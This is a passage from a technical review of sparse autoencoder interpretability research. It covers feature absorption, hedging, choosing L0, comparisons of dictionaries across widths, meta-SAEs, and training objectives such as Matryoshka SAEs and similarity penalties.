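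SAEs trained on the same kind of sentences tended to split such a property across many latents that had no clear interpretation. The researchers could still edit the order with these SAEs, but they had to change more latents. They also reproduced this over-splitting in a toy model, which suggests it is not specific to GPT-2 Small or this task.

The identity for absorption suggests one possible cause. Suppose a general feature with direction p always occurs with one of ten equally likely details, each with its own perpendicular direction cᵢ and a strength of ½. A faithful dictionary needs two active latents per input, with an L1 penalty of 1.5. A dictionary with ten latents, each with direction p + ½cᵢ, needs only one, with a penalty of about 1.12. Because the general feature never occurs without a detail, no general latent remains, and each of the ten replacements has a recall of 10% for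 the general feature. In the animal example, a partial "animal" latent remained because half of the parent's occurrences had no child.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse with width, but a dictionary with too few latents has a different problem. A latent that should represent one feature also picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this feature hedging in their paper *Feature Hedging*.

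Suppose that a parent is active on 30% of inputs and a child on 10%, always with the parent. Both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. The SAE has one latent and is tied, meaning that its encoder and decoder use the same direction d, which has length 1. With no offsets, the reconstruction is (d · x)d and its squared error is ‖x‖² − (d · x)². The average of ‖x‖² does not depend on d, so minimising the error means maximising the average of (d · x)². If d contains an amount u of the parent's direction and v of the child's, this average is

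0.2u² + 0.1(u + v)² = 0.3u² + 0.2uv + 0.1v²

The first term on the left covers the 20% of inputs with the parent alone, and the second covers the 10% with both. Subject to u² + v² = 1, the maximum is at about (0.92, 0.38), whereas the parent's true direction is (1, 0). Hedging cuts the average error from 0.10 to about 0.06, but when the parent occurs alone, the reconstruction wrongly includes the child at a strength of about 0.35.

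Sparsity does not prevent this, because the latent fires on the same 30% of inputs with either direction. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for a similar case, in which the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and both features occur together on 10%. The minimum again lay between the two features, and adding an L1 penalty did not move it.

Correlated features can cause hedging even without a hierarchy. When a one-latent SAE was trained on two independent features, its latent matched one of them cleanly. When the features were positively correlated, the latent also included some of the second feature, although a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help. Adding a second latent prevented hedging in both correlated cases. When the features are a parent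 and child, however, a second latent makes absorption possible.

The researchers tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the content that the new latents take over. The "hedging degree" measures how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new latents' directions, compared with their shift along 64 random directions. The researchers used the decoder because absorption by a new child latent changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

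On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest tested. L0 had a much smaller effect. In one SAE of width 8,192, the researchers added a single latent, which came to represent stylesheet links in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this content represented "rel", an attribute that such links use. This looks like the predicted relationship between a general and a specific feature. Random directions may be too weak a baseline for the hedging degree, because training probably moves latents mostly along directions in which the activations vary. The fall with width is therefore better evidence of hedging than a score slightly above zero.

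Changing only the width therefore tends to reduce either absorption or hedging while increasing the other. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several widths together, reduce absorption but have more hedging in their small inner dictionaries.

### Why the wrong L0 mixes features

Latents can mix features even when the dictionary is wide enough. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features active at once. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at each L0.

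If L0 is too low, too few latents can fire to represent every active feature. Suppose that features i and j are both active at strength 1, with perpendicular directions wᵢ and wⱼ, but only latent i can fire. If latent i has the true direction wᵢ, the squared error is 1, because feature j is missing from the reconstruction. If latent i instead tilts slightly towards feature j, to wᵢ + εwⱼ scaled back to length 1, and the encoder tilts in the same way, the error falls to (1 − ε)²/(1 + ε²).

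With ε = 0.1, the error falls from 1 to about 0.80. The tilt adds only about 0.01 to the error on inputs where feature j is absent and about 0.02 where both latents fire. The gain is proportional to ε and the losses to ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss when some inputs have more active features than the SAE allows, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

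The theorem does not fully explain the researchers' experiments. It covers SAEs without offsets and predicts a positive tilt between any two features that compete for a place. But in tests with five features, each active 40% of the time, the tilt depended on how the features were correlated. The researchers started an SAE at the correct dictionary with an L0 of 1.8, below the true L0 of 2. Four latents gained a positive component of the fifth feature when it was positively correlated with theirs, a negative component when it was negatively correlated, and none when it was uncorrelated. The offsets in the trained SAEs probably account for the difference, because they can reproduce a missing feature's average, so other latents only have to cover deviations from it.

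Negative mixing could be common in language, where most pairs of specific topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Steering a model with that latent would then push the activation in a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, because the SAE no longer needs an efficient code. If two latents can fire where only one feature p is active, the SAE can reconstruct p as ½(p + g) + ½(p − g) for any direction g. The reconstruction loss then does little to favour a single latent p over the pair p + g and p − g.

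In an experiment with 50 correlated features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was wrong. The SAE trained at 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error at equal L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

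Training that began with an L0 of 20 and gradually reduced it to 11 still found the right features. Training that began at 2 and rose to 11 did not fully recover. Starting too high is therefore safer than starting too low when the right L0 is unknown.

### Choosing L0

Mixing puts parts of the same features into many latents, which should make the latents' directions more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring this with c_dec, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. If two otherwise perpendicular latents of length 1 contain amounts γ₁ and γ₂ of the same extra feature, their cosine similarity is γ₁γ₂ instead of zero. They propose training SAEs at a range of L0 values and looking for the L0 where c_dec is lowest.

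In the test with 50 features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11, and it stayed close to 11 when the researchers put the features into superposition in 40 dimensions. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The right L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width. Even at an L0 of 7.6, the narrow SAE had some hedging.

The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs of width 32,768 on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The true L0 of these models is unknown, so they compared c_dec with performance on more than 100 classification tasks in which a probe could use only a few latents. For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum as L0 varied. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range and rose sharply at low L0. In both models, performance peaked at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where c_dec began to rise sharply. The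 researchers estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma is 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed, which were not limited to that layer, have an L0 below 100.

The first-letter experiments fit less well. In the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers, the average F1 score for letters was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50. The SAEs differed in width and training method, and the best value varied by letter, so this is not a direct contradiction, but the results suggest that no single L0 suits every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents on layer 12 and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, performed much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

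The researchers recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values, alongside labelled tests where these exist. Using it requires training many SAEs. Their attempt to adjust L0 automatically worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models. The measure also assumes that the true directions are close to perpendicular. If related features have similar directions, the dictionary with the lowest c_dec may not be the most accurate one.

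### Telling the failures apart

Absorption, hedging and a wrong L0 can all make a latent fail to match the feature it seems to represent. They differ in which part of the latent is wrong and in how the latent changes with width and L0.

| | Absorption | Hedging | L0 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | The general latent misses particular children | The latent can fire on all the right inputs | Many latents are noisy or have low recall |
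| Directions | The parent's encoder contains a negative amount of the child, and the child's decoder contains the parent | The encoder and decoder contain similar amounts of a feature with no latent of its own | Most latents contain positive or negative amounts of correlated features |
| Wider dictionary | Usually worse | Better | Can be worse unless L0 also rises |
| Higher L0 | Usually better | Little change | Better, up to the correct value |

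To check for absorption, a practitioner can train a probe for the general property and examine the inputs that the probe detects but the latent misses. These misses should be concentrated on particular child features, and the latents that fire on them should contain the probe's direction. Low recall alone is not enough evidence, because it is common in any SAE with a low L0. Ablating the latents with and without the probe's direction then shows whether the model uses that direction. In over-splitting, there is no good general latent, and a classifier needs many latents to detect the property.

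Hedging is harder to separate from the effects of a low L0, because both come from the reconstruction error and affect the encoder and decoder similarly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard mixing at low L0 as a form of hedging. The two have different remedies, so the best test is to vary width and L0 separately. If extra latents remove the unwanted content from the old ones, the dictionary was too narrow. If raising L0 at the same width removes it, L0 was too low. If many latents are clean but others get worse as L0 rises, L0 is probably too high.

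Absorption also raises c_dec, so a high value does not by itself identify the cause. In the animal example, the directions p and p + c have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, compared with zero in the faithful dictionary.

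## What comparing dictionaries of different sizes shows

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence, such as how an SAE's dictionary changes with its width. This evidence is hard to interpret because width affects absorption and hedging as well as the number of features an SAE has room for.

### Reading structure from splits

One heuristic is to look for the width at which dictionaries start to agree. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed it in 2022 in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They argued that two dictionaries that agree are probably both right, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. To measure agreement, they matched each latent in the smaller dictionary with the most similar latent in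 the larger one and averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. The average should rise until the smaller dictionary has one latent per feature, then level off or fall slightly, because surplus latents die and dead latents aren't expected to be similar across dictionaries.

This worked on artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions. The similarity peaked at about the true number of features, and dictionaries up to eight times that size still recovered almost all of them. But on a small six-layer language model, dictionaries of different sizes often had quite different latents, and the similarity had no clear peak. One of the researchers later strongly suspected that these SAEs had not been trained long enough. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate of over 100,000 features for a model with 256-dimensional activations, because many readers took it too seriously.

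The heuristic assumes that surplus latents die and that wrong dictionaries differ from each other. Absorption gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. A surplus latent can lower the loss by replacing a general latent on some inputs, and dictionaries trained with the same loss tend to make the same mistake. In the animal example, two dictionaries that both learn the directions p and p + c match perfectly, but neither has a latent that fires on all animals.

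Another heuristic treats splits as a tree of concepts, which assumes that each latent in a wider dictionary descends from exactly one broader latent in a narrower dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for every coloured shape. A wider dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The "blue square" latent then descends from both "blue" and "square", so the splits do not form a tree.

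The same example shows that the most specific latents are not necessarily the basic units. "Blue square" is more specific than "blue", but it combines a color and a shape, so a latent that fires on fewer inputs isn't always closer to being indivisible. In the extreme case, if every activation had the same length, a TopK SAE with one latent for each distinct activation could reconstruct the data perfectly using one active latent per input, but its latents would just be a list of the inputs.

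### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. They tested completeness with SAE stitching, which moves latents from one SAE to another. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum over its latents, so a latent from one SAE can be added directly to another's sum. If adding a latent from a larger SAE lowers a smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the combined SAE probably represents the same information twice.

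The researchers call these novel latents and reconstruction latents. An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, describes reconstruction latents as ones that "sparsify" information the smaller SAE already has. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues instead counted a latent as novel if its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

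Researchers trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE, 657 had no close match in the 768-latent SAE. Differences between training runs can explain only a small part of this mismatch, because 94% of latents had a match when the researchers compared SAEs of equal size. Adding all the unmatched latents to the 768-latent SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of these latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

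They then replaced groups of latents in the smaller SAE with similar groups from the larger one, which almost always lowered L0. In some groups, one latent had split into two more specific ones, as in ordinary feature splitting. In others, a latent from the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as "blue square" does.

The threshold can misclassify such combinations. A latent that combines two perpendicular features equally has a similarity of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. One that combines three equally has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it adds no information. The fall in error is still direct evidence that the narrower SAEs were missing something. Two Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B gave a similar result, with a threshold of 0.4.

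Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used an average of four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions in a GPT-2 SAE. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

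The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A language model also read descriptions of the meta-latents active for a latent and picked that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The wrong options were descriptions of random latents, though, so knowing the general subject was often enough. Choosing between descriptions of a latent for Einstein and one for another German physicist would be a harder test.

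The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that wide dictionaries contain many combinations of directions that narrower dictionaries represent separately. It is weaker evidence that the wide latents are only combinations, because almost half of the variance in their directions remains unexplained. In the Einstein latent, for example, some of the unexplained part could be specific to Einstein.

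### A uniqueness theorem for dictionaries of any size

Peng and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion about SAEs. They assume a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a weighted sum of the directions of M "atomic" features, or atoms. The weights are never negative, and at most K of them are positive on any input. The directions also satisfy the lower restricted isometry property.

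Hillar and Sommer's theorem compared only dictionaries of equal width. Peng and colleagues compare the atoms with a rival dictionary that has m directions and at most k active at once, and also satisfies the isometry property. They assume that every set of K atoms occurs together, with varied enough strengths that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting codes. If the rival reconstructs every activation exactly and is not simply the atoms in another order, then:

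k ≥ K in every case

k > K if m = M

k ≥ 2K if m < M

So no exact dictionary can be sparser than the atoms, and an exact dictionary with fewer directions than there are atoms must sometimes use at least twice as many directions as the dictionary of atoms does. The theorem does not rule out other dictionaries with more than M directions and k ≥ K.

The assumption about strengths explains why "blue square" latents do not contradict the theorem. If blue has strength s, square has strength t, and the two vary independently, their sum can point anywhere between the two directions. A single "blue square" latent reproduces only one ratio of s to t, so no finite set of combination latents can reconstruct every case exactly with one active latent. An SAE's reconstructions need not be exact, however. If s and t are uniform between 0 and 1 and the directions are perpendicular, the best single direction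 leaves an average squared error of 1/12, out of a total of 2/3. One combination latent captures 87.5% of the squared length with one active latent instead of two, which may be worth the error when L0 is limited.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues also ask what happens when a dictionary is too small for all the atoms. Their recovery principle is that it will still contain the most common ones. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and number the atoms from the most to the least common. The average number of active atoms outside the m most common is

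T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

According to the theorem, a dictionary of width m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same inputs. The theorem requires a dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible and whose limit on active latents equals K. Each atom must also sometimes occur without any given other atom, and the strengths must be well spread out.

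The researchers give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for the pair would be efficient on most days, but describing a tree on its own would then require another word meaning "without the pavement". The ordinary words "tree" and "pavement" therefore work better in a small vocabulary.

The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose that pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², so T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. Even if C were 1, a dictionary with 4,096 latents would be guaranteed to recover only about the 64 most common atoms, and one with 131,072 about 362. In the proof, C exceeds 10²⁹⁰⁰ when K is 32, so the theorem guarantees nothing at realistic widths unless the dictionary has room for every atom. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is fairly weak, and SAEs recovered a much larger share of atoms in their simulations. The theorem is therefore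 more useful as a reason to expect a pattern than for predicting how many latents will match.

### Why a lost parent might return

Hierarchies need a separate theorem because a child never occurs without its parent. Peng and colleagues consider families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. A dictionary of width m recovers all three members of family i if pᵢ ≥ C · T(m/3), where p and T are now defined over families and m/3 is rounded down.

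In this version, recovery means only that the latents fire on the right inputs. Their directions can still differ from the atoms. If p and c are the directions of a parent and child with strengths s and t, then for any λ ≥ 0

sp + tc = (s + λt)p + t(c − λp)

Both sides use two latents that fire on the same inputs, so the true directions give neither better sparsity nor lower reconstruction error. This is the absorption identity with the opposite sign. Absorption subtracts a share of the child's strength from the parent's latent, whose activation cannot go below zero.

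The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that a child can be stronger than its parent. When it is, full absorption leaves an error. If the two always have equal strength, as in the earlier animal example, there is no error. Peng and colleagues assume that their atoms vary in strength, but it is unclear how often real parent and child features vary in this way.

They explain splitting with "molecules", their term for learned directions that combine several atoms. Suppose every pet in the data is a cat or a dog. With room for one latent, an SAE learns a mixture of "pet", "cat" and "dog" that fires on both animals. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn each atom separately, so one latent fires on all pets again. The researchers call the temporary loss of this general latent mesoscale feature splitting.

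The number of active latents matters as well as the width. The two-latent dictionary uses one latent per animal, while the three-latent dictionary uses two. If the SAE can activate only one latent per animal, extra width will not recover "pet". Peng and colleagues suggest that the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had too strong a sparsity penalty, so their San Francisco latents are molecules that share a direction for the area.

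### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each model, doubling the width at each step from 512 to 131,072. The limit on active latents, k, was 32 for widths up to 4,096, 64 for widths above that up to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest widths.

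A latent counted as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every wider SAE. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents were persistent. Matching latents by the correlation between their activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. At width 32,768, a less favourable case, only 48.5% of the Gemini latents and 38.9% of the Nemotron latents had matching directions in both of the wider SAEs. Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

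A latent can persist across widths without being an atom. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in order of how much variance they explain, so the first 512 components are always among the first 1,024. PCA would score 100% on this kind of test, even though its directions depend heavily on the data.

Comparing SAEs trained on different data is therefore more informative. The researchers trained SAEs of width 16,384 on the full data, on sources with Wikipedia text, on sources without it, and on two random groups of sources. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in an SAE trained on another of these sets, compared with at most 15% for PCA, where the median was 1%. The Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia sets shared no sources, so this is good evidence that many latents do not depend on one particular collection of text.

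But PCA is a weak baseline. Its directions must be perpendicular, and components that explain similar amounts of variance can rotate into each other after a small change in the data. Some of the mismatches between SAEs probably also come from randomness in training and would have occurred even with identical data.

The two embedding models had less in common with each other. At width 131,072, about 11,000 latents, or 8%, matched a latent in the other model with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, about 27,000 did. The shared latents included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code.

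The researchers tested hierarchies of categories using labelled sets of English words, cities and species. For each category, such as a first letter or a continent, they chose the latent and threshold with the best F1 score on part of the data and tested them on the rest. The average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level, from broad categories to narrow ones. No SAE could reliably detect a city's continent until the researchers embedded a question about the continent along with the city's name.

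They also looked for hierarchies within a single dictionary, which avoids relying on splits. They linked two latents as parent and child if the parent usually fired when the child did but also often fired without it. The widest Gemini SAE had 114,762 such links, including chains from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns" and from "Music" to "Jazz" to "John Coltrane". A child can have several parents, so the links need not form a tree.

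### The letter "a"

Words that begin with "a" gave the clearest example of a parent feature that disappeared and came back. The parent is the first letter, and the children are the two-letter beginnings "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". The table shows the recall of the best general latent at three widths of the Gemini SAE, and of the separate latents for each beginning.

| Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
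|---|---|---|---|---|
| General "a", width 512 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.877 | 0.993 |
| General "a", width 2,048 | 1.000 | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.388 |
| Separate latents, width 2,048 | none | 0.873 | 0.887 | 0.783 |
| General "a", width 131,072 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.980 |
| Separate latents, width 131,072 | 0.871 | 0.749 | 0.798 | 0.765 |

The general latent detected 326 of the 339 test words beginning with "ab" at width 512, but only 80 at width 2,048, where a separate "ab" latent detected 296. The same happened with "ap" and "as". The researchers found no effective separate latent for "ah" at width 2,048, and the general latent still detected every "ah" word. The general latent therefore detected fewer words only in the groups that had gained their own latents, which is the pattern expected from absorption.

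The general latent's direction changed very little, however. The researchers approximated the narrower SAEs' directions as combinations of directions from the widest SAE. The general latent's coefficient on the "a" direction was 0.91 at width 512 and 0.92 at 2,048. At width 2,048, the separate "ab" latent mixed the two directions, with coefficients of 0.85 for "ab" and 0.36 for "a". Anyone who compared only decoder directions would conclude that the "a" latent had persisted and would miss the fall in recall.

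At width 131,072, the general latent detected 322 of the "ab" words while a separate "ab" latent was present. This contradicts the view that dictionaries only become more specific as they widen. But k had also risen, from 32 to 128. When the researchers retrained narrower SAEs with k = 128, the dip disappeared, and they concluded that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. They did not train the widest SAE with k = 32, so the experiment does not show whether extra width alone would have restored the general latent.

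Raising k also reduced the share of persistent latents at width 4,096, from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. The higher k that kept the general "a" latent intact therefore gave less agreement across widths. Peng and colleagues take this as support for increasing k along with width, but it also means the headline figure of 70% depends on k.

### What a match can establish

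Matches at the 0.7 threshold are very unlikely to be accidents, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But an equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a similarity of 0.71 with each of them, so an atom in one dictionary can match a two-atom molecule in another. Under a stricter rule that accepts a match only if neither latent has another candidate, 25% to 57% of latents still matched across training sets. This rule excludes ambiguous matches, but it could still accept a molecule that has only one candidate.

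Another weakness of the analysis of molecules is that it treats latents in the widest SAE as stand-ins for atoms. One latent at width 4,096 responded to several senses of "transform", and decomposing it gave directions for the Transformers films, electrical transformers and change in general, among others. These seem more natural units, but they could split again in a wider dictionary.

Leask and colleagues did nearly the reverse when they decomposed latents from a wide dictionary into meta-latents that resembled latents from a narrow one. Both decompositions can work because if one dictionary contains p and c and another contains p and p + c, the directions in each can be written as sums or differences of directions in the other. Deciding which pair is more basic requires other evidence, such as how the strengths vary, which inputs activate each latent or what the network does with each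 direction.

It is also uncertain whether the results extend to the inner layers of a language model. An embedding model represents a whole text as one vector and gives texts with related meanings similar vectors, whereas an inner layer's activation represents a single token and also carries information for predicting the next one. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such layers next.

### Where the two accounts meet

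The two groups agree that narrow dictionaries miss features, that many latents are combinations, and that pressure for sparsity helps to create these combinations. Neither group expects any width it tested to give a complete list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the width to suit the task. No width was consistently best in their tests on eight classification data sets, which used one latent at a time.

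Leask and colleagues doubt that making SAEs larger will be enough to produce canonical units, and they are unsure whether such units exist. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, expect more and more atoms to appear as SAEs grow, provided that L0 is suitable.

L0 could explain much of the difference. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, L0 rose only from 35 to 44 while the width increased 128-fold. Their two Gemma SAEs had an L0 of just over 40, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for that layer is 200 to 250. On Peng and colleagues' account, SAEs with so few active latents should contain many molecules, so they would expect the Einstein result.

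Researchers could also test this account on GPT-2 by training a wide SAE with a higher L0. If the account is right, the SAE should be able to represent "scientist" and "German" separately, giving the Einstein latent a more distinctive direction. Latents for related concepts should have less in common, and a meta-SAE should explain less of their variance. Peng and colleagues found a similar change in their Gemini SAEs. Among the best latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072, although k also doubled between those widths.

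## Choosing a training objective for hierarchical and multi-dimensional features

Raising L0 weakens the incentive for absorption but does not remove it, so several groups have changed the training objective. Their methods make different assumptions about the features, so the right choice depends on whether the researcher suspects a hierarchy, one feature scattered over several similar latents, or a feature that needs more than one direction.

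### Nested dictionaries

For hierarchies, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next like a Russian doll. They choose sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where the last is the full width, and minimise

‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖²

Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. In the main experiments, BatchTopK enforces sparsity, and a small extra term trains latents that have stopped firing. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE is the special case with only one size.

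The animal example shows why this protects a general latent. In that example, 15% of inputs are dogs, with activation p + c, and another 15% are other animals, with activation p. The table gives the average squared errors of three possible dictionaries for an SAE with two latents and nested sizes of 1 and 2.

| Dictionary | First latent | Error with the first latent only | Error with both | Sum |
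|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | p, on every animal | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Absorbing | p, on animals other than dogs | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Hedging | p + ⅓c, on every animal | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The absorbing dictionary does badly because its first latent does not fire on dogs, so at size 1 it leaves all of p + c unexplained. Its L0 is still lower than the faithful dictionary's (0.30 versus 0.45), but its reconstruction error is now higher.

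However, the faithful dictionary doesn't have the lowest error either. If the first latent includes a share δ of the dog direction, and the second latent adds the rest when the animal is a dog, the sum of the errors is 0.15 × (2δ² + (1 − δ)²), which is lowest at δ = ⅓. The first latent then adds a third of the dog direction for every animal, and no other latent can remove it when the animal isn't a dog. This is hedging, which a limit on L0 again cannot prevent. The nested loss causes it by making the inner dictionary reconstruct inputs that it has too few latents to represent.

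The protection also requires the parent and child latents to be on different levels. If both are in the smallest dictionary, every term of the loss includes both, so the loss favors absorption as much as before.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, drawing new nested sizes at random for each batch. An ordinary SAE learned parent latents that stopped firing when a child was present. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with only a small overlap between parents and children. Its training adjusted the sparsity penalty to match the true L0, which is unknown for a language model.

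A small model trained on children's stories gave a more natural example. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on words for girls and women, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for both names and a general latent that still fired on both.

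The largest test trained a Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate in the first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE usually needed only one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions, compared with 55% for the BatchTopK SAE, which suggests that fewer of the Matryoshka SAE's latents were combinations.

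The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and training took about 50% longer. Weighting the errors towards the larger dictionaries improved the language model's predictions but increased absorption, so the trade-off is adjustable. On models trained to play board games, where researchers know many of the relevant features, the method had no clear advantage and did slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that this is because those models have small activation spaces, and a high L0 uses up much of the space.

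Other methods also target hierarchies. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) separates top-level latents from low-level ones and, like the Matryoshka loss, penalises the top level's error on its own. It also pushes the encoder direction of each top-level latent to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others, to discourage duplicates. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead, using matching pursuit. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same latents will appear in another training run.

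### Penalising similar latents

Absorption and splitting often produce latents with similar directions. For example, the directions p and p + c have a cosine similarity of 0.71. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalises high cosine similarity between decoder directions. It needs no assumption about which latents are general and which are specific.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, argue that a penalty should also consider when the latents fire. Ordinary sparsity rules assess each input separately, so nothing encourages an SAE to use the same latent for the same feature on different inputs. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularisation, adds up activations over a whole batch. Let Zᵢ be the list of latent i's activations on the batch, let j be the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and let ρᵢ be their cosine similarity, or zero if it is negative. The penalty is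 the average over all latents of

ρᵢ² × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so splitting the same activations across two lists gives a larger total length than putting them in one. The weight ρᵢ² keeps the penalty from merging unrelated latents.

In a batch of 100 inputs from the animal example, with all decoder directions scaled to length 1, the faithful dictionary's "animal" latent fires at strength 1 on 30 inputs and its "dog" latent fires at strength 1 on 15. Their activation vectors over the batch therefore have lengths √30 and √15. In the absorbing dictionary, the "animal" latent fires at strength 1 on 15 inputs and the "dog" latent fires at strength √2 on 15, so the lengths are √15 and √30. The two dictionaries have the same sum of lengths, so only the weight distinguishes them, with ρ² equal to 0 for the faithful dictionary and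 ½ for the absorbing one.

The lengths do favour the faithful dictionary when the parent often occurs alone. Let A be the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs without the child, and B the sum of the child's squared strengths. Jin and colleagues show that more absorption increases the sum of the lengths once the absorbed share is above

1 / (1 + √(A/B))

In one of their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, 88.1% of the absorbing pairs were above this value. The median of A/B was about 82, which puts the threshold at about 0.10. For a typical pair, the batch lengths discourage heavy absorption but slightly favour absorbing the first tenth. Below that point, only the weight on similar directions pushes absorption towards zero, much as OrtSAE's penalty does. The theoretical guarantee therefore does not ensure that absorption will disappear.

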